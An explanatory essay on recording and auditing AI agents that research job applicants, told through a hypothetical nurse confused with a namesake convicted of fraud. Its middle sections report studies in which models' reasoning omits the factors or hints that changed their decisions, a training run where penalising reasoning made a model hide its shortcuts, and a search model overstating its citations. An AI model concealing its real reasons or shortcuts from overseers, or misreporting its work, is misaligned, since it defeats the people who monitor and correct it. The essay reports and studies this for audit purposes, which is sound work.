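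Citations also depend on layout and chance. For *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved everything a GPT-5.4 agent received while answering 129 everyday questions. The agent typically received 12 documents and cited six. The researchers then replayed the saved searches. When they changed only one page, rewriting it with headings and lists but keeping the same facts, that page received an average of half a citation more per answer. When they regenerated the answer without changing anything, 15% of the yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the agent cited a particular page, changed.

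The same experiment shows why a log can't establish influence by itself. Moving a document up or down the search results changed its chance of being cited by only 8 percentage points in the main test and not at all in a second one. Yet the agent cited 85% of the documents that search ranked first and 43% of those ranked fifth. Most of that gap probably existed because search engines put better pages first, so the citation rates alone would overstate the effect of position.

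### What the software keeps by default

Many agents search through a service run by the company that supplies the model. OpenAI's *Web search*, its current guide for developers, and its other documentation describe what comes back:

| Item | What the developer gets |
|---|---|
| Search queries | Usually included, but not always |
| Pages opened | A log entry for each, if the agent uses a reasoning model |
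| Pages cited | The address, title and position in the answer |
| All pages consulted | The addresses, but only if the developer requests them |
| Text of those pages | Not part of the source list |
| The model's reasoning | An encrypted version, on request |
| Model and settings | Whatever the developer saves from its own request |

The guide describes the fuller list both as the addresses "retrieved" in a search and as those the model "consulted", so a developer can't be sure whether it separates the pages the model read from those the search only returned. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface provides no complete list. xAI lists the sources its search encountered, but if a developer turns off citations in the text, the list doesn't show which sentence each source supports.

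Providers' logs have also been incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from the spring of 2025. Perplexity's models typically visited ten relevant pages and cited five. GPT-4o's logs listed almost exactly the pages it cited, but 7% of its citations pointed to pages missing from the logs. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs, although the model may have cited some pages from memory.

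Several companies may hold part of the record. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, or longer if the law requires it. These logs can include prompts and responses, though some customers have agreements that exclude their content. Microsoft sends web searches to a Bing service with separate terms, and its usual data-protection agreement doesn't cover those searches. The hospital may therefore have little control over queries containing Ana's name. The vendor keeps whatever it chose to log, and the hospital may have only the dossier.

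A model provider that keeps its log for only 30 days could delete it before Ana knows there is anything to ask for, because Colorado gives the hospital 30 days after rejecting her to send its explanation.

A deployer or vendor that uses a separate search service can save the text its agent receives. Selvam and Ghosh used one that sent their agent up to 10,000 characters of text from each page, and they saved all of it. If the search happens inside the provider's service, the vendor may never receive the text. It could open the same addresses afterwards, but a newspaper, for example, might have added a correction to its article or deleted it. OpenAI also lets developers restrict searches to stored copies of pages, so the agent may have read an older version than a visitor would have seen at the time.

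A vendor that saved only the redirect links from an agent's search tool could be unable to identify the agent's sources if the links stopped working. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), researchers had to resolve such links from Gemini 3 Pro's search tool to find out which pages the model had cited.

### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

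A recruiter could ask the agent why it recommended rejecting Ana. The model would write a new explanation, which may leave out what mattered and can even get simple facts wrong. In a small trial by Agent Ecosystem Testing, an OpenAI search model that is no longer available often overstated how many sources it had cited.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether this reasoning mentions what changes a decision. They gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one example, the model rejected an applicant, citing his debts, then approved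 him with the same debts and a different religion. If he had received the first explanation, he would have wasted his appeal arguing about his finances.

The reasoning that hiring models give can also omit what influenced their decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found differences of up to 12% in interview rates, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' reasoning gave only neutral justifications.

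The dossier usually reveals less than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. He examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.4% |
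| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint about two-thirds of the time. These figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase. In a related study, *Lie to Me* (2026), two methods of judging whether models acknowledged hints gave rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

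The reasoning is still worth saving, since it mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases. If the agent wrote that the profile's address matched Ana's, she would know what to challenge. But the profile may have had an effect even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. OpenAI gives developers its models' full reasoning only in encrypted form, so a vendor using those models can store it but can't show it to Ana.

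Training can make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, according to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less, though the run was small and wasn't part of the training of any model Google released.

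A screening vendor could make a similar mistake by penalising its agent for mentioning gossip. The agent might then keep using gossip without mentioning it.

Written reasoning may also become less complete as models change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets the model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

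### What the model already knew

A log of pages also misses anything the model learned in training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models rely on that training in answers that come with sources. They took answers containing a fact, usually a date, that also appeared in the pages supplied to the model. They changed that fact throughout the pages and asked the question again. A model that gave the new version was using the pages, and one that repeated the original was answering from memory.

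The models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the researchers could classify. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation. An automated check of whether the cited pages supported the answer was no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. According to Abbas and colleagues, this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has already written.

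The models were small and fairly old, and the result depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. The questions were also about well-documented facts, whereas a model has probably learned little about Ana.

But the model may have learned about the other Ana Silva if newspapers covered her trial. In that case, removing the article from the search results wouldn't remove its influence. The vendor could ask the model about Ana with web search turned off and treat any mention of fraud as a warning. This wouldn't prove that memory affected the dossier, because a model can contain information without using it.

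### A minimum reading record

A reading record should let a reviewer see what the agent received and repeat its work as closely as possible. It needs at least these fields:

| Field | What the vendor or deployer stores | What Ana receives |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Date, software, exact model version, settings and written instructions | Date, names and versions |
| Applicant's details | Everything the agent had to identify her | All of it |
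| Searches | Each query in order, with every result's rank, address, title and snippet | All of it, minus other people's private details |
| Pages opened | Original and final address, time, live or stored copy, and any failure to load | All of it |
| Text | The full page and the exact passages that reached the model | The passages, plus enough of the page to understand them |
| Identity match | Details that agreed, conflicted or were missing on each page | All of it |
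| Findings | Each finding with the passages behind it, or a note that there were none | All of it |
| Output | The dossier, scores, cutoff, recommendation and recipients | All of it |
| Reasoning | Any readable reasoning, with a warning that it may be incomplete | The parts about her |
| Influence | The results of any runs with pages removed | The pages that changed the result |

Comparing the full page with the passages would reveal anything important that the software cut off, and the record of failed pages would show whether the agent missed the nursing register.

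One entry in Ana's copy could read:

> Page 6 of 9 is a people-search profile for "Ana Silva". The agent opened the live copy on 3 March at 10.42. The profile matched your name, city and street address but gave no date of birth or licence number. The dossier does not cite it. The agent recommended an interview in 9 of 10 runs without this page, and rejection in 8 of 10 runs with it.

She could then challenge the identity match with the hospital and ask the people-search site to correct its profile. Producing the last two sentences of the entry requires extra runs, so a vendor might do those runs only when someone disputes a decision. Without those sentences, the entry would show that the agent read the profile but not that the profile mattered.

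Most of the technology for recording what an agent read already exists. Strauss and colleagues propose that AI providers expose a standard log of each search step and each source cited. They point to existing tools such as LangSmith and OpenTelemetry, which record what software does at each step. Each web page would have a stable identifier, usually a hash of its address, which is a short code computed from the address that almost certainly changes if the address changes.

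They aimed to show publishers when AI systems use their work, so for Ana the log also needs to include the identity match and a hash of the page's text. The page's address isn't enough, because it stays the same when a newspaper edits an article. Selvam and Ghosh used hashes to confirm that they had changed only one part of each saved search.

Vendors that search through a model provider's service would also need the provider to return the text of each page.

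### Objections to keeping and sharing the record

Storage is a weak objection to keeping a record of what the agent read. If all 40 results came with 10,000 characters of text, one applicant's record would take about 0.4 megabytes, and records for 10,000 applicants would take 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Screenshots would take far more space, but redaction would probably cost more than storage. Vendors could limit the cost of redaction by preparing an applicant's copy only when she asks for it.

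Privacy is a better reason for caution. A search for Ana also returns pages about other people named Ana Silva, so a vendor that saved all its results would build files on people who never applied for anything. It should encrypt the records, use them only for disputes and audits, and delete them once the time for challenging a decision has passed. People can have up to five years to sue under the FCRA. A vendor could delete unused pages sooner, but it would first have to test whether they influenced the result. Otherwise it might delete the people-search profile just because the dossier didn't cite it.

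Some sources may fear retaliation. Suppose a former colleague wrote under a pseudonym that Ana had bullied her. Ana could already find the post if it is public, but she would learn from the record that the hospital had rejected her because of it. The hospital could tell her only that someone had accused her of bullying at a previous workplace, and let an independent reviewer read the full post. If even that would identify the colleague, the hospital should have to choose between protecting the colleague and relying on the post, because Ana can't answer an accusation she knows nothing about. The choice is harder if the post alleges that Ana endangered patients. The hospital could then refer the allegation to the nursing regulator, which can investigate without revealing who made it.

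Vendors might want to withhold much more than trade secrets justify. The vendor could show its written instructions and scoring method only to a regulator, court or independent auditor. Whether to disclose the agent's queries is harder to decide, because a competitor could collect records from many applicants and work out the vendor's search templates. But Ana needs to know whether the agent searched for her name with the word "fraud", since that helps explain why it found the other woman. A competitor could also easily imitate a list of search phrases without seeing anyone's record.

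Applicants could learn from the record how to format flattering pages so that agents cite them, but vendors have more room to game it. A vendor could run its agent three times and save only the run that looks best, or bury the profile among hundreds of irrelevant pages. Rules for reading records should therefore require vendors to record every run and to give a hash of the complete record to someone outside the company when they deliver the dossier. The hash would expose later edits, but neither requirement would catch a recruiter who also typed Ana's name into an assistant on his own phone.

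## How to audit an agent that researches people

A record of what the hospital's agent read can show how it attributed another woman's fraud to Ana, but not how many other applicants it has wronged in the same way. To estimate that, an auditor runs the agent on many cases with known answers, or changes one thing at a time and checks how the dossier changes.

### Changing one trait

In a paired test, the auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for one trait, such as a name that suggests a different ethnic group. If refusal rates differ by more than chance would explain, the trait must have influenced the decisions.

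The pairs have to be identical except for the feature being tested. Privacy International found that the recruitment platforms Manatal and Talenteria both scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than ones written by people, even though ChatGPT had left a placeholder where one candidate's degree should have been. But ChatGPT had reused the wording of the job description, so the software may just have been matching keywords.

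The auditor also has to decide how small a difference is worth finding. If the agent refuses a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 reflects the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise in refusals from 10% to 20%, n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 per group. A rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 per group, and one from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800. Using pairs can reduce these numbers because differences between candidates cancel out. If only 12% of pairs received different decisions, about 90 pairs would be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 20%.

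In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether AI agents discriminate when they act. They wrote 48 fictional profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and made six versions of each, with names suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models made 7,909 decisions. Of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions, four showed differences larger than chance would explain, all in hiring. In those four, applications with white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. The largest gap in decisions was for Claude Sonnet, which advanced 50% of the applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a difference of only seven decisions out of 48. Because each group had five names, the results can't show whether the models reacted to the group or to particular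 names.

An auditor who compares the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs will see apparent bias even when there is none. This happens because the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is, on average, 2.25 times the gap between two. Morla and colleagues made this comparison in an earlier draft of their study and mistook the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for substantial disparity.

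Paired tests are harder when the agent searches the web, because a different name leads to different pages. If Ana Silva does worse than an invented applicant called Anna Smith, the model may be biased, or its search may have found the fraud story about Silva's namesake. The auditor can give the agent identical pages under both names to isolate the model's reaction to the name. Letting the agent search freely also captures harm caused by namesakes.

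### Running the agent again

Running the agent repeatedly on the same person shows how much the outcome depends on luck. If an error occurs in 30% of runs, an auditor has a 70% chance of missing it in one run but only a 3% chance of missing it in ten. If it occurs in 5% of runs, the auditor has a 60% chance of missing it in ten runs and needs about 60 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it.

Privacy International created ten identical listings for each of two jobs and submitted the same CV once to each listing. Talenteria scored the CV for the technologist job between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10. Manatal gave the CV 28% on eight of ten submissions and different scores on the other two. It also rated the same ChatGPT-written CV 55% on one submission and 78% on another. Talenteria's AI interviewer scored identical scripted answers for the legal job between 4.9 and 6.0. Ten submissions are enough to show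 that scores vary, but too few to estimate how often a real candidate would lose an interview because of it.

A system can be fair to groups and still treat individuals arbitrarily. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Priest told the models to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. In the final test of 1,000 complaints, the rates at which groups got money differed by no more than half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. When GPT-5-mini decided, 22.9% of complaints won money in some styles but not in others.

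Priest also checked that the systems weren't ignoring what they read. Changing relevant facts, for example by adding a documented bank error, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style. Any audit needs a check like this, because without one, an agent that gave everyone the same score would look fair and consistent.

None of these three studies tested live web research. Morla and colleagues supplied profiles and returned nothing when a model requested more information. Priest supplied complaints, and Privacy International supplied CVs. Chernakov and colleagues did test an agent that searches the web, but they reported no rate of wrong matches. Published audits therefore provide much more evidence about how models evaluate a file than about whether agents put the right facts in it.

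If an agent searches the web, the auditor should repeat some runs with saved pages and others on the live web, days apart, to separate the model's variation from changes in the web. Neither kind of run tests accuracy, because an agent can wrongly blame an applicant for the same fraud every time.

### Namesakes with known answers

To measure wrong matches, the auditor can recruit volunteers with common names, search for each of them and ask them to mark which pages are about them. The auditor then gives the agent exactly the details the hospital would supply and counts its wrong matches, missed matches and answers of "can't tell". Repeating the test with dates of birth added shows how many mistakes the hospital could prevent by supplying them. In the US, a vendor covered by the FCRA may supply a report about a person if that person instructs it to in writing, so the auditor should get written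 instructions from each volunteer.

Volunteers know which pages are about them, but they aren't typical applicants. People with criminal convictions are less likely to sign up, so a test on volunteers is a poor measure of how often the agent misses true records.

Suppose the agent makes no wrong match in 300 tests. If its true error rate were 1%, it would still have a 4.9% chance of this result (0.99³⁰⁰), so the auditor can say with about 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 1%. Among 10,000 similar applicants, about 100 could still be matched to someone else's record. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests approximates this upper limit, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests. The tests must also be independent, so running the agent ten times on each of 30 volunteers is not equivalent to testing 300 people.

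The result applies only to people like the volunteers. If every volunteer had a namesake with bad press but only one applicant in five does, a 1% error rate in the test would mean a rate of about 0.2% among all applicants. This assumes that the agent makes this mistake only about people with such namesakes. The auditor should also report what share of the agent's flags are correct, for the reason shown in the earlier calculation of false matches.

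### False pages that only the agent can see

To test how the agent treats false claims, the auditor can run it twice on the same applicant, once with an added page that falsely accuses the applicant of theft and once with a harmless version of that page, and then compare the dossiers. The auditor doesn't have to publish either version, because a program between the agent and the web can insert the page into the search results and supply its text when the agent opens it.

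Auditors should invent applicants whose names no search connects to a real person in the same town. A web address ending in ".example" can't belong to a real website, but a model may recognise it as a sign of a test and behave more carefully. Some of the invented applicants should have genuine-looking references from small, unfamiliar clinics. Otherwise, an agent that treats every source as unreliable would pass the audit.

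Like the published attack experiments, this test can't show whether an attacker could get the page into real search results.

If the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the auditor may be unable to place a program between the agent and the web. The auditor could instead publish harmless pages, for example about two invented women with the same name, one of whom won a baking prize and the other a sailing race. If a dossier credits one woman with both wins, the agent has merged two people. However, an agent that searches for a name plus "fraud" may never find these pages. The vendor should also delete its profiles of the invented women afterwards, because a real applicant could one day have the same name.

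### Hiding one page at a time

The same program can hide a page from the agent, which then repeats its whole search. If the dossier changes more than it does between runs with nothing hidden, the page influenced it.

A large effect takes few runs to detect. In the earlier example, the agent recommended rejecting Ana in eight of ten runs with the people-search profile and one of ten without it. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time. If hiding a page lowered the rejection rate only from 50% to 30%, the auditor would need about 90 runs with the page and 90 without it to detect the effect. Hiding pages in pairs can reveal two that support the same mistake, but nine pages make 36 pairs, so even ten runs per pair would add 360 runs.

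Removing pages shows which ones the agent relied on, but not whether they were true. For example, hiding the nursing register would also change Ana's score, even though the register is correct.

### Checking live decisions

Laboratory tests can't show whether recruiters pass on dates of birth, read the dossiers or ignore the warnings in them. To find out, the auditor has to check real dossiers against the original pages and, where possible, ask the applicants.

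A random sample is a poor way to find false accusations because most applicants have no adverse findings. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 applicants, the agent flagged 293 people, so a random sample of 300 dossiers would include only about nine of them. Auditors would do better to check every flagged dossier, plus a sample of the others for anything the agent missed.

An auditor might use a second model to check the agent's dossiers. Priest had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 look for changed facts in the rewritten complaints. Both caught at least 98% of the changes he ordered as a test. But Opus found material changes in 3.3% of the ordinary rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. Models therefore seem useful for finding blatant errors in dossiers, but people need to settle the less obvious ones.

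Disputes are another source of evidence. If the vendor accepts several complaints about the same article, its matching probably has a fault that affects other people. A low number of complaints proves little, as with the low dispute rates for background checks.

### What New York City's audit measures

New York City requires a yearly independent audit of some automated hiring tools for bias, but not for accuracy. Under the rules, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 Hispanic women and 50 of 100 white men, and no group has a higher rate than the men, the women's ratio is 0.8. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the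 two. The employer must publish a summary, but the rules set no minimum ratio.

Equal impact ratios don't show that the agent's facts about applicants are true. If the agent shuffled its dossiers at random among all the Hispanic women who applied, and did the same within every other group, nearly everyone would be judged on someone else's record. But each group would have the same scores and selection rates as before, so the impact ratios wouldn't change.

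The ratio can also hide unequal harm when most people pass. If an agent clears 99% of one group and 95% of another, the impact ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 that US regulators commonly use as a warning level. But the agent rejects the second group five times as often. For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the overall median, which reveals little about who gets rejected when an agent rejects only the lowest-scoring 5%.

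The law is also limited to hiring and promotion, so it doesn't cover renting or lending. An employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the hospital gave Ana's dossier and her interview equal weight, it wouldn't need an audit. Employers must also disclose the type and source of the data that a covered tool collects, which could help Ana more than the audit does.

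Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner.

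Several states have chosen not to require audits. Colorado dropped a planned requirement to assess AI systems every year, according to Epstein Becker Green. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants but not to audit their tools, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut courts and California agencies may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers a reason to test for bias, but not to check whether an agent has confused one person with another.

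### What outside auditors can't get

An outside auditor may not be able to use the agent, because vendors sell to employers and may forbid testing in their contracts. Privacy International used free trials, which lacked some features and didn't show what a rejected candidate could see or challenge. Results also go out of date quickly. One vendor, Talenteria, told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month, so a yearly audit could describe software that the vendor has since replaced several times.

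Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more, but *Mobley v. Workday* shows the limits. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He and other applicants allege that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age, sex and disability. They asked for the data, code and results from the company's bias tests of a feature that compares applicants' skills with a job's requirements.

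On 28 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected all three. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had never given the material to a regulator, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. Beeler also held that Workday kept the privilege despite mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The district judge upheld her decision in June, but it doesn't bind other courts.

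The raw applicant data is not privileged, so the plaintiffs could in principle run their own tests. But Beeler found that Workday doesn't control its customers' data, and in July the court added that Workday doesn't possess it either, because the data is in customer accounts that Workday can't freely open (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). The plaintiffs therefore have to request the data from the employers, although some employers had already referred them to Workday.

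The best argument for privilege is that companies may test more honestly if opponents can't use the results against them. But a vendor could also run its accuracy tests under privilege, learn that its agent often confuses people who share a name, and tell neither its customers nor the applicants. Houston Harbaugh notes that tests done to satisfy regulators are harder to keep secret, and that a company risks losing the privilege if it cites good results in its defence. Lawmakers who want the public to know how often these agents are wrong should therefore require accuracy tests with published results, and let companies keep their lawyers' advice private.

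### A plan for the agent that screened Ana

An independent auditor with access to the hospital's records and the vendor's agent could run these tests:

| Question | Test | Agent runs | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it still blame Ana for the fraud? | Replay her saved pages 50 times with only her name and city, and 50 times with her date of birth and licence number added | 100 | Any dossier that says the conviction is hers |
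| Which pages led to her rejection? | Ten runs with all nine pages, then ten without each page and each pair | 460 | A page about someone else changes the recommendation |
| How often does it confuse other people? | One run on each of 300 volunteers who have a namesake with bad press | 300 | Any wrong match, if the hospital wants evidence of a rate below 1% |
| Does it believe false or outdated pages? | 200 invented applicants, half with an anonymous accusation and half with a charge that a court dismissed, each run with and without the adverse page | 400 | It states the accusation as fact or omits an available dismissal |
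| Does a name alone change the result? | 200 invented profiles, each with identical pages under two names | 400 | Refusals differ by more than chance would explain |
| What happens in practice? | Check a year of adverse findings, disputes and a sample of 300 other dossiers | None | A finding that its source doesn't support or that concerns someone else |

That makes 1,660 runs. Agents in the deanonymisation experiment cost $1 to $4 per attempt, so these runs would cost roughly $1,700 to $6,600. Recruiting volunteers and checking pages would probably cost much more. The hospital should set the failure limits before it sees any results, and repeat at least the namesake test whenever the vendor changes the model.

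Replaying Ana's search would also show whether the hospital or the vendor needs to fix the problem. If the agent links her to the conviction only when it lacks her date of birth, the hospital can prevent the mistake by supplying the date. If the agent has the date and still links her to the conviction, the vendor has to repair the matching, and the hospital should stop using the agent's criminal findings until the vendor does. In either case, the hospital should recheck everyone it rejected over a reported conviction and invite anyone it wrongly rejected to apply again, starting with Ana.
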